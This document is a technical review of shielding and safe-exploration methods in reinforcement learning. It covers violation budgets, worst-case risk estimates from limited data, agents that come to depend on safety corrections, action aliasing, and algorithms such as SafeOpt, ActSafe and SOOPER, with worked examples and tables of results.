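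3. The shield permits the proposal if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is no more than the current budget.

In the icy grid, a fall needs a budget of 100%, since the violation has then happened. An edge move leads to a fall 3% of the time, so the budget b that remains after a successful move satisfies

0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × b = current budget

Starting from 10%, the budget drops to 7.2% after one edge move, 4.3% after two and 1.4% after three. A fourth edge move would need at least 3%, so the shield blocks it. Moves on ordinary ice use none of the budget. This shield permits exactly the three edge moves that the requirement allows, while the even split permits none.

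The fourth move is no more dangerous than the first, but by then the agent has used up most of its budget.

### Why no shield can permit every acceptable policy

A classical shield permits no avoidable risk. When the requirement is that violations never happen, it makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both once the requirement allows some risk.

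The proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side, it can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause a violation, and the risk limit λ is 50%. An agent that chooses the harmful action on only one side, either the left or the right, has a risk of 50%, which is acceptable. An agent that chooses it on both sides has a risk of 100%.

Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent proposes the harmful action. The shield can't determine whether the agent's policy is acceptable, because it can't observe what the agent would have done on the right. Blocking the action interferes with an acceptable policy, but permitting it on both sides lets an unacceptable policy through.

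Heck and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- An **optimistic shield** calculates the risk as if the agent would have made the safest choices everywhere it didn't go. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and permits actions until the total exceeds the allowance. In the example, the harmful action on the left adds 0.5 × 100% = 50%, which just fits, and so does the one on the right. This shield never blocks an acceptable policy, but it lets the agent with a 100% risk through.
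- A **pessimistic shield** calculates as if the agent would have made the most dangerous choices everywhere else. The side the agent didn't visit then uses up the whole 50%, so the shield blocks the harmful action on both sides. It is always safe but blocks both acceptable policies.
- A **saturated shield** settles the matter in advance, for example by permitting the harmful action on the left and never on the right. It is safe, and it can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. There are usually many such shields, and each one excludes some acceptable policies.

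The violation budget gets around the theorem because the agent must supply more than its next action. Before the coin toss, it must assign a budget to each side, such as 100% on the left and 0% on the right. The average is 50%, so the shield accepts the plan and enforces the budget for whichever side comes up. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under their shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the model and the values for the lowest achievable risks are exact.

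Heck and colleagues can approach a saturated shield step by step, though they have no algorithm that computes one directly. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through recorded histories of the agent's choices. They permit each recorded choice if, with that choice added, even the most dangerous permitted policy would still meet the bound. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

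The program can also build this shield online, from the agent's own episodes. It then blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating after every step would avoid that delay, but Heck and colleagues prove that it breaks the guarantee. In the coin example, the shield would permit the harmful action on whichever side the agent landed, because the other side would still be closed. The agent could therefore cause a violation whichever way the coin fell. A shorter update interval makes this shield less strict than the requirement allows, even though each update looks safe on its own.

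### How much the shields permit in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated tasks, with three agents and three risk bounds for each. The table shows the results for λ = 20% and a greedy agent, which maximises reward and ignores safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Corridor with a pit | Small drone map | Large drone map |
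|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% / 100% | 24.0% / 100% | 91.2% / 100% |
| Classical | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% |
| Fixed margin above the safest action | 12.5% / 73.5% | 24.0% / 100% | 13.9% / 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 12.5% / 100% | 24.2% / 100% | 58.6% / 96.7% |
| Built online | 12.5% / 93.6% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 19.7% / 73.3% |
| Built from a million recorded steps | 12.5% / 96.8% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

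The corridor shows how much a strict shield can block unnecessarily. The greedy agent has a risk of 12.5% there, so it meets the 20% bound without a shield. The classical and pessimistic shields still block 98% of its actions. The 2% they allow is one action in a 50-step episode, which suggests the agent got stuck after its first move and kept proposing actions that the shield rejected. The shields built from the agent's own behaviour block only 3% to 6% of its actions.

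At the other extreme, the optimistic shield let the risk reach 58.6% on the large drone map. When an agent chose actions at random in the corridor, the shield let the risk reach 73%, although the bound was 5%.

Designers find shields like the fixed margin hard to tune because they can't predict from the rule itself how it will perform. On the large drone map, the fixed margin had fewer violations and blocked fewer actions than either constructed shield. On the small map, it blocked nothing and broke the bound.

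Shields that permit more actions while staying safe take more computing time. A million queries on the small drone map, including simulator time, took 377 seconds with the classical shield, 608 with the one built from recordings and 1,471 with the one built online. The last two are slower because they solve a small optimisation problem for each query, and the online version also updates itself. They needed up to about 430 MB of extra memory, while the classical shield needed about 10 MB or less.

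Longer episodes also slow the shield, because it tracks whole histories. On the small drone map, the online version handled 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes. In most tasks, the shield built from recordings was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

A simpler version uses only the current state, not the history. On the large drone map, it allowed no more actions than the classical shield. But in a power-management task, it sometimes allowed more than the full-history version, because once it had allowed an action in a state, that action stayed allowed on every later visit.

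### When the shield has to estimate the risk

All of these results assume an exact model. If the probabilities are estimated from data, the shield can use either the best estimate or the worst value that is plausible given the data. Brorholt and colleagues' shield uses the worst plausible value by default.

Suppose 3% of the observed moves in the icy grid ended in a slip. The calculations in the table use the upper end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a range for an unknown probability that is valid for any sample size. The violation budget is assumed to be 10%.

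| Moves observed | Highest plausible slip risk | Edge moves permitted per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 3 |
| Risk known exactly | 3% | 3 |

The ice is equally slippery in every row, and only the amount of data differs. The worst-case shield permits as much as the exact shield only after about 10,000 observed moves.

A real model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their ranges to be correct at once. To keep the same overall confidence with 1,000 possible transitions, each range has to be much wider. After 100 observed moves, the highest plausible slip risk would then be about 16%, so the shield would permit no edge moves.

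The statistical method also affects how strict a shield is. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that gives the same margin of error for rare and common events. For a single probability estimated from 100 observations at 95% confidence, it adds 13.6 percentage points to the estimate, so the highest plausible slip risk would be 16.6% instead of 8.5%. They acknowledge that other methods could give narrower ranges.

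Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested worst-case shields on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The shields met the safety requirement at every sample size for which the program could build one. The agents earned less reward with few samples and more as additional samples narrowed the ranges. Shields that used the best estimates often let agents earn more, but they frequently missed the safety requirement at small and medium sample sizes. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the evidence that the worst-case shields are safe comes mainly from the proof.

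Galesloot and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and never explore. On a simulated frozen lake, shielded agents trained on small datasets learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. Unshielded agents did not reach the goal either, and their policies included unsafe actions. With larger datasets, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. Shielding therefore did not reduce the reward agents got from the same data, although they still got much less than an agent with a perfect model could.

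In one Pac-Man test, the average over the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average over all unshielded runs. When data are scarce, the actions a worst-case shield blocks are often ones whose value the agent has also estimated badly.

### When no action meets the threshold

A strict absolute threshold can rule out every action in a state, even though the agent still has to act. This happens in dangerous states and also in harmless ones with too little data.

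When no action meets the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's library permits the least risky actions. Galesloot and colleagues also permit any action whose worst-case risk is within κ of the lowest, and they set κ between 1 and 5 percentage points. Suppose the threshold is 20%, κ is 5 points and the available actions have worst-case risks of 30%, 34% and 60%. Their shield permits the first two, so the agent may take a 34% risk under a 20% threshold. The formal guarantee doesn't apply in such states, because it assumes that some action always meets the threshold.

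Jansen and colleagues' relative rule never blocks every action, because the safest one always passes. They also discuss scoring each action by the risk it would carry if the agent made the worst possible choices afterwards. A single check would then cover all later behaviour, but they warn that such a shield might leave no permitted action or restrict the agent too much.

With a violation budget, this problem can arise only before training starts. If the lowest achievable worst-case risk is above λ, the program can't build the shield, as happened with small samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man. The designer can then collect more data or accept a higher λ, which is easier than dealing with a silent exception during training. Once the shield exists, the agent always has a permitted action, because every new budget must be at least the lowest achievable risk in the next state.

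### Was the blocked action acceptable?

When harm is rare, replaying a blocked action in a simulator is an almost useless way to check whether the intervention was a false alarm. An edge move in the icy grid succeeds 97 times out of 100, so nearly every blocked move would look acceptable in the replay, including the fourth, which breaks the requirement.

The true risk is a better standard for what is acceptable, but it is a property of the whole policy. In the corridor, the greedy agent had a risk of 12.5%, below the 20% bound, so the classical shield blocked acceptable actions. In the coin example, whether the harmful action on the left is acceptable depends on the rest of the policy.

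A shield can also block acceptable actions when data are limited. After 100 observed moves, a worst-case shield blocks the second edge move. This is a false alarm, because the true risk of two such moves is only 5.9%. The decision was still reasonable given what the designer knew, since the data were compatible with a risk of over 16% for the two moves together.

If the shield doesn't track how much of the allowance the agent has used, the designer can switch to one that does. If the ranges are too wide, more data will narrow them. Raising the threshold would unblock the action in both cases, but it would also let through actions that are too risky.

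## Does an agent that is often corrected learn to be safe by itself?

A shield that replaces each dangerous action before it takes effect can prevent every accident in training and still leave the agent with dangerous habits. The agent learns from what happens after its actions, but the shield removes the bad outcomes that would discourage dangerous ones. Whether the agent stops proposing such actions depends on what the learning algorithm records after a correction.

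### One learning update under three rules

Suppose a robot stands just to the right of a pit. It proposes stepping left, into the pit, so the shield makes it step right instead. Stepping right earns no immediate reward and leads to a state where the highest estimated value of any action is 8. The robot currently estimates the value of both steps at 4, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and there is no discounting. The penalty in the last row is 10.

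| Rule | Estimate for left after one update | Estimate for right after one update | Estimate for left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Credit the executed action | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Credit the proposed action, minus a penalty | 1 | 4 | −2 |

Under the first rule, a single correction makes the robot prefer the pit. In the long run, both estimates reach 8, because both actions have the same result while the shield is on. If the designer then removes the shield, a robot that breaks ties randomly will step into the pit half the time.

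The second rule never updates the estimate for left. That does no harm here, because the estimate for right immediately overtakes it. But if the estimate for left had started at 10, it would have stayed there, and the robot would have proposed left on every visit.

The third rule distinguishes between the two actions. The robot learns that it loses 10 points for proposing a step towards the pit, but it still doesn't learn how bad the pit is.

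### How often 880 agents became dependent

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these rules in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training ...* by training 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. In the docking tasks, the safeguard enforces a speed limit that drops as the spacecraft approaches its target.

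The experiments covered four safeguards, an explicit and an implicit version of each of two types. A simplex safeguard hands control to a backup controller just before the system would leave its safe set. An active set-invariance filter (ASIF) changes the agent's action only as much as needed to keep it safe. The explicit versions use a safe set defined in advance, while the implicit versions simulate the backup controller to check whether the system could still recover.

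Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents in each of five configurations: the three rules above and two without a safeguard, one of which penalised actual violations. They tested each final policy 100 times, with the safeguard on and off. They call an agent dependent if its performance drops significantly without the safeguard.

They also used two learning algorithms: PPO, which learns only from data its current policy has just collected, and SAC, which reuses older data. SAC rarely learned to dock, so the table shows PPO agents in the two-dimensional docking task. The last two columns are averages per episode, and each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

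| Safeguard in training | Penalty for corrections | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Interventions, safeguard on | Violations, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | no | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | yes | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Implicit simplex | no | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Explicit ASIF | no | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
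| Explicit ASIF | yes | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | no | 96% | 19% | 290 | 115 |
| Implicit ASIF | yes | 95% | 77% | 205 | 156 |

Here the penalty prevented dependence with only one of the four safeguards. It worked better in three dimensions. When agents ran without their safeguard there, the penalty reduced violations from over 130 per episode to about one for agents trained with either simplex version and six for those trained with the explicit ASIF.

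The docking rate may not reveal whether an agent depends on corrections to stay safe. Agents trained with the explicit simplex and no penalty docked almost as often after the simplex was removed, but they committed 155 violations in an average episode of 230 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on correction, and that the random seed partly determines which ones. They recommend the explicit simplex with a penalty, and suggest that simplex safeguards work better because they intervene late and leave the agent more room to explore. The size of the penalty may also matter, though they did not vary it. In the docking tasks, each corrected step subtracted 0.001 points and a successful docking earned 1 point, so 200 corrections took away only a fifth of the reward for docking.

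The most effective configuration overall had no safeguard and penalised actual violations. These agents ended up with about one violation per episode in the two-dimensional task, but they had to break the rules during training to learn them. Their docking rate ranged from 68% to 93% across four sets of runs, although the safeguard played no part in their training, so small differences between docking rates in the table mean little.

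A high intervention rate also isn't proof of unsafe behaviour. When Hamilton and colleagues tested these agents with the explicit ASIF on, it intervened 135 times per episode, yet the same agents committed only 1.2 violations per episode with it off.

Crediting the executed action failed badly with PPO. Agents trained this way almost never docked, even with the safeguard on. On the pendulum, they lasted an average of 65 of the 200 steps once the safeguard was off, while all other PPO agents completed the full episode. With SAC, crediting the executed action worked well on the pendulum.

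### Snake with and without the shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues also removed the shield after training in their two-player version of Snake. Their program calculates the risks for the next crossing by weighting each position the snakes could be in on arrival by its probability under a model of the opponent.

A shield that only blocks actions gives the agent no feedback about them. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also tried "informed" shields, which deduct 100 points for every blocked action in a state, including actions the agent did not propose. They trained agents with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps, and all the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one.

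The table shows how many of 1,000 games the finished policies won. These agents earned points for cutting off the opponent, which encouraged risky play. The percentages are the highest collision risk the training shield allowed, which was 1% for the last column.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without feedback, 1% | 698 | 906 |
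| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 |

When the agents played without a shield, the one that had trained without a shield won the most games. Feedback from the strict informed shield made up less than half of the difference (78 of 172 wins). Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalty may be hard to learn from because it applies to a move that could lead to a collision later, while an unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the crash. The pattern was similar for a more cautious agent that focused on collecting apples, although strict informed shielding clearly reduced its collisions compared with the other shielded versions.

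With the shield back on, the four agents performed about equally well. Their win counts differed by at most 19, and each count has a standard error of about 9. The shield prevented all collisions, so the agents lost only when the opponent collected its apples first.

### A guarantee for use without intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present an algorithm called SAILR that trains agents to work without a shield. Like Goodall and Belardinelli's check, SAILR estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. But it compares this with the risk of using the backup policy immediately, and intervenes if

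risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup policy > η

If the backup policy has a 2% risk of harm and the margin η is one percentage point, the safety check blocks actions with a risk above 3%. In a state where even the backup policy can't prevent harm, no action is much worse than following it, so the agent may explore freely.

After an intervention, the backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but SAILR gives the learning algorithm a record in which the episode ends at the proposed action with a penalty p, which Wagener and colleagues set to 1. Under the ordinary penalty rule, the robot beside the pit loses 10 points for stepping left but keeps the 8 it can earn after its rescue. Under SAILR, the target for stepping left would be −1 and the later rewards wouldn't count, so the agent can't profit from being corrected.

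Wagener and colleagues prove two limits for the final policy when it runs alone:

risk ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy from the start + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε/p

lost return ≤ (p + 1/(1 − γ)) × P + ε

Here σ allows for errors in the risk estimates, and ε is the difference between the agent's return and the best possible return in the modified record. P is the probability that the comparison policy, such as the best safe one, would trigger an intervention. All the probabilities give less weight to later steps.

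The margin η has to be very small for the first limit to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies η by 100, so a margin of 0.01 percentage points adds one point to the limit on risk, and a margin of one point adds 100, which makes the limit meaningless. But a smaller margin weakens the second limit, because the comparison policy then triggers more interventions and P rises.

The agent also has to learn the modified task extremely well. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, returns can reach 100, but with p = 1 a shortfall of only 0.05 allows five extra percentage points of risk. Raising p to 10 would reduce this to half a percentage point for the same shortfall and, with P = 1%, would raise the limit on lost return only from 1.06 to 1.15.

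The guarantee holds only if every state has at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. Otherwise, the agent may learn to collect reward on the way to a dead end and incur the penalty there.

In one experiment, a half-cheetah, which is a simulated running robot, had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. A simple intervention rule predicted the height only one action ahead. It prevented all violations during training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this rule probably left the robot with no acceptable action in some states. When the rule predicted several steps ahead, the final policies were consistently safe without it.

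### When many proposals become the same action

Corrections can also slow learning when the shield stays on, because different proposals can lead to the same result. For example, if a shield caps a robot's speed at 1 m/s, proposals of 1.2, 2 and 5 m/s all make the robot move at 1 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

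Correction causes trouble because many agents with continuous actions learn from the slope of an estimated return. A neural network called the critic estimates the return of each action, and training shifts the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. If the best speed is 0.8 m/s, an agent that proposes 2 m/s should learn to slow down. But the safety check reduces every proposal above 1 m/s to 1 m/s, so the estimated return is flat there and training doesn't lower the proposed speed. The robot keeps driving at 1 m/s. If the agent also steers, it can still learn to steer better, because correction removes only the part of the learning signal perpendicular to the safety boundary.

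Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the correction in training. In the first, it is part of the environment, so the critic judges the agent's proposals and learns a flat curve. In the second, it is part of the policy. The critic judges only executed actions, and the program calculates

slope for the proposal = slope at the executed action × change in the executed action per unit change in the proposal

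At a proposal of 2 m/s, the last factor is zero, because a slightly slower proposal still becomes 1 m/s.

The correction can be treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The best achievable return is the same either way, and some algorithms with random policies make identical updates. With deterministic policies, the results can differ. When several proposed actions are corrected to the same safe action, which is called aliasing, the true value curve is flat across them. An imperfect critic may still give a slight slope there, which can help if the correction is part of the environment, whereas the gradient is exactly zero if it is part of the policy. In the reported experiments, aliasing did more damage when the correction was part of the policy, but with suitable fixes that approach matched or outperformed the other across a range of environments.

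Their analysis also suggests why crediting the executed action failed with PPO. For a stochastic policy, an unbiased update adjusts the probability of the proposed action, using the return that followed the executed one. Hamilton and colleagues' rule instead adjusted the probability of the executed action, which the policy might hardly ever have chosen.

The usual fix when the correction is part of the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

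penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, proposals of 1.2, 2 and 5 m/s receive penalties of 0.04, 1 and 16 points, so proposing a lower speed always reduces the penalty until the proposal reaches the limit. A fixed penalty would be the same for all three, so a lower proposal would not reduce it unless it met the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents often did better with proportional penalties than with fixed ones or none, including in tests on real quadrotors.

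If the correction is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't remove the zero factor. The program can instead add the distance between the proposed and corrected actions directly to the training objective. In one illustration, this moved the policy to the safety boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, which learns to predict future penalties from the proposed actions and has nearly the same effect as a penalty in the reward.

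### When a high intervention rate matters

If the shield will stay on, an agent's dependence on it may do very little harm, as in Snake. But a high intervention rate still harms learning if the corrections make it unclear which way the agent should change its actions. The docking agents may have had a similar problem in three dimensions. With three of the safeguards on, they docked in 50% to 68% of episodes without a penalty for corrections, and in 89% to 94% with the penalty. The penalty did not bring a similar improvement in two dimensions.

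If the designer plans to remove the shield, perhaps because it is too slow for the robot's own computer, frequent corrections late in training are a warning sign that the agent depends on it. A low correction rate does not rule out dependence, since a looser threshold or a faster check can also lower the rate. The designer can test for dependence directly by running the final policy in a simulator without the shield and counting violations as well as completed tasks.

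## Why do agents stay in known-safe regions, and does updating the check more often free them?

A shield that blocks an action also prevents the agent from learning what it does. This matters when the shield blocks the action only because the program has too little data on it. A cautious shield uses worst-case estimates for anything uncertain, so it keeps the agent inside its known-safe set, the states, actions or policies that the data so far show to be safe. The agent then collects no data outside the set, the estimates there stay uncertain, and the shield keeps blocking. Ji and Filieri warn that a very low threshold could also confine an agent to safe regions, although their test never blocks an action.

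### How far one measurement reaches

Suppose a robot has one adjustable setting, x, and its safety score must stay at or above a threshold. A test at x = 0 gives a score of 1, and the designer knows the score can change by at most 2 per unit of x. The score at a distance r from the tested setting is therefore at least 1 − 2r. A threshold of 0 permits settings up to 0.5 away, while a threshold of 0.6 permits only those up to 0.2 away.

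Repeating this check on the same measurement always gives the same answer. To expand the permitted range, the robot has to test a setting near the edge of that range, and the program has to recalculate the range from the result.

Suppose the true score falls steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 0.4 at x = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at x = 1. The robot always tests the highest permitted setting.

| Test | Threshold 0: setting, score, new limit | Threshold 0.6: setting, score, new limit |
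|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1.00, 0.50 | 0, 1.00, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.76, 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.64, 1.02 | 0.28, 0.66, 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0, the robot can use the whole range after three tests. With a threshold of 0.6, the settings between 0.33 and 0.67 are unsafe, and the robot's steps get shorter as it approaches them. It never gets past 0.33, even though x = 1 is exactly as safe as the setting it started from.

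No series of tests can cross such a gap. If a safe setting is a distance r from an unsafe one, its score must be less than the threshold plus 2r, so the range it certifies ends before the unsafe setting. The robot could still reach the far side if it could go around the gap by adjusting a second parameter, or if the designer already knew a safe setting there.

Measurement errors shorten the permitted range. If a measurement can be off by 0.1, the program has to use a score of 0.9 at x = 0. The range then falls from 0.5 to 0.45 with a threshold of 0, and from 0.2 to 0.15 with a threshold of 0.6, so the stricter check loses a quarter of its range and the looser one loses a tenth. Repeating the test at x = 0 can average out random errors, but it can't extend the range beyond the original 0.5 or 0.2.

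### Testing at the edge on purpose

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning controllers, expands its known-safe set in this way. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, describe its method and propose a cheaper version called CoLSafe. A setting here is a complete list of controller parameters, and a test is one experiment with those parameters. CoLSafe starts from at least one setting that the designer knows to be safe and repeats four steps:

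1. From the measurements so far, it calculates a lower and an upper limit for the reward and the safety score of each setting.
2. It adds a setting to the known-safe set if the lower limit at some known-safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least the threshold. L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.
3. It lists the known-safe settings that might earn more than the best one so far, and those where a good result could certify a setting outside the set.
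4. Among these, it tests the setting with the widest gap between its limits.

The settings near the edge may earn little reward. A program that chose settings only by their reward would skip those near the edge, even if the best setting lay just beyond it.

SafeOpt estimates the scores with a Gaussian process. The computing time for the simplest form of Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of experiments, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. CoLSafe uses a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ, and its computing time only doubles when the data doubles.

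The disadvantage is an extra margin of error. A setting's score may differ by up to Lλ from the scores of the neighbours in its average, and more data don't reduce this difference. In the example above, with L = 2 and λ = 0.1, the program would have to subtract 0.2 from every estimate. A smaller λ reduces the margin but leaves fewer measurements to average.

Baumann and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe had the larger known-safe set after one experiment but had stopped expanding it by the 60th. SafeOpt kept expanding its set and eventually certified settings that CoLSafe could not reach. By the end of the 410 experiments, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose the next test on a laptop, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds.

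CoLSafe also improved the reward faster on a real robot arm, starting from the manufacturer's controller, and had no failures. Baumann and colleagues caution that the difference in exploration speed depends on the chosen settings and may not hold for other problems. The difference in computing time is more general, and it limits how often a designer can update. An hour-long update may be acceptable when each experiment takes a day, but not when each takes a minute.

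### Sending the agent where its model is uncertain

Keeping an explicit list of safe settings works for a controller with a few parameters, but a neural network has too many. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the list by learning a model of how the environment responds to actions and using it to evaluate whole policies.

Many models usually fit the data. ActSafe calculates a policy's expected cost under the worst of these models and permits the policy only if this cost stays within a limit d. It first chooses the permitted policies that lead the agent to where the model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the policies that earn the most reward under the same limit.

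An agent can use new data to certify a policy it has never tried. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the agent knows that driving at 1 m/s is safe. Because the strength of the brakes is uncertain, the worst-case cost of driving at 2 m/s is 12, so ActSafe excludes that policy. The agent then practises braking at 1 m/s. If the results rule out the models with weak brakes and the worst-case cost of driving at 2 m/s drops to 8, ActSafe allows the faster policy.

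As and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof requires a well-calibrated model, a set of safe policies to start from, and a very large number of exploration episodes. That number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

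Far fewer episodes were enough in simple simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, where ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. Without its worst-case estimates, the same method broke the safety limits but earned more reward afterwards.

In tests with camera images, As and colleagues used several neural networks as models and treated the disagreement between them as uncertainty. On new navigation tasks where reward came only at the goal, ActSafe earned much more reward than an agent that looked only for reward, and it broke the safety limit on only one task. On a cart-and-pole task that also had rare rewards, an agent that chose actions at random failed even though it was allowed to be unsafe. Random exploration is therefore a poor substitute for directed exploration, even when safety doesn't matter.

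The image-based agents had help with the hardest part of the loop, because they collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour for the first 200,000 steps. According to As and colleagues, this phase is comparable to supervised practice and made up less than 5% of the data. A robot that can't practise under supervision would need to get this knowledge from another source, such as a simulator.

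### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

An existing policy can supply that knowledge. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy trained in an imperfect simulator or on old recordings. It might earn little reward, but it stays within the safety limit. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent explore as long as

cost so far + estimated future cost under the cautious policy < d

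where the estimate covers the agent's proposed action followed by the cautious policy, and later costs count for less. If the sum reaches d, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a surcharge for every uncertain state and action along the way.

Suppose the cost limit d is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts another 3 under the cautious policy. An uncertainty penalty of 4 brings the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the penalty may fall to 2. The total is then 9, so the agent is allowed to go ahead. Under the same limit, it can now enter places that the cautious policy would have avoided.

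Between episodes, the agent practises in its learned model. A practice episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from that point. The agent therefore loses only the extra reward it could have earned by staying in control, whereas Wagener and colleagues apply a fixed penalty for each intervention. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it can expand its safe options while it learns the task. ActSafe explores before it seeks reward, so it can perform poorly during the first phase.

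Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit.

They then trained a small remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the safety requirement throughout. The requirement limits the average cost, so it doesn't rule out an occasional bad episode.

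The method's proof assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. A policy that is safe only in the states it usually visits doesn't meet this condition, and the agent may have to use it in unfamiliar ones.

### Updating a shield every 250 to 2,000 episodes

SafeOpt, ActSafe and SOOPER are designed to seek out informative data. Brorholt and colleagues instead rebuild their shield from whatever data the agent happens to collect. They acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily lead to the best shield, because the shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried.

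Their measurements show this loop. They compared the estimated probabilities with the true ones across each environment and found that most of the reduction in error came with the first update, after 1,000 episodes. Later updates refined the estimates along the agent's usual routes but barely changed the overall error. In one environment, an agent with the default shield followed a few narrow paths to its goal, while an agent whose shield used the true probabilities moved much more freely.

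Brorholt and colleagues then varied the update interval from 250 to 2,000 episodes. In a run of 10,000 episodes, this means building the shield 40 times or only five times. The environments were:

- **Aircraft:** keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion:** walk around a predator without slipping towards it.
- **Sinkholes:** reach one of several goals while avoiding holes.
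- **Crossroads:** choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one.
- **Gravity:** visit checkpoints near a gravity well, where later checkpoints are riskier, or leave early through an exit.

Each cell gives the final policy's reward and the share of its episodes that were unsafe, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
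|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

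More frequent updates freed the agent only in the sinkholes, where it earned much more reward at a slightly higher risk. Near the gravity well, they had the opposite effect. With an interval of 250, the final policies were always safe but earned a negative reward, as an agent would if it received the small penalty for each step and left without visiting many checkpoints.

In the antlion environment, frequent updates made the agent less safe and less successful. In the aircraft environment, they nearly doubled the share of unsafe episodes and hardly changed the reward. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best.

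They don't explain these differences, but one cause may be their shield's fallback rule. When no action meets the threshold, the shield permits any action within one percentage point of the safest. Suppose three actions have worst-case chances of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.8% of staying safe for the next 100 steps. They are within one point of each other, so the shield permits all three. The agent then tries one of them often, and at the next update the estimate for that action rises to 60%. The other two are now far below the safest, so the shield blocks them.

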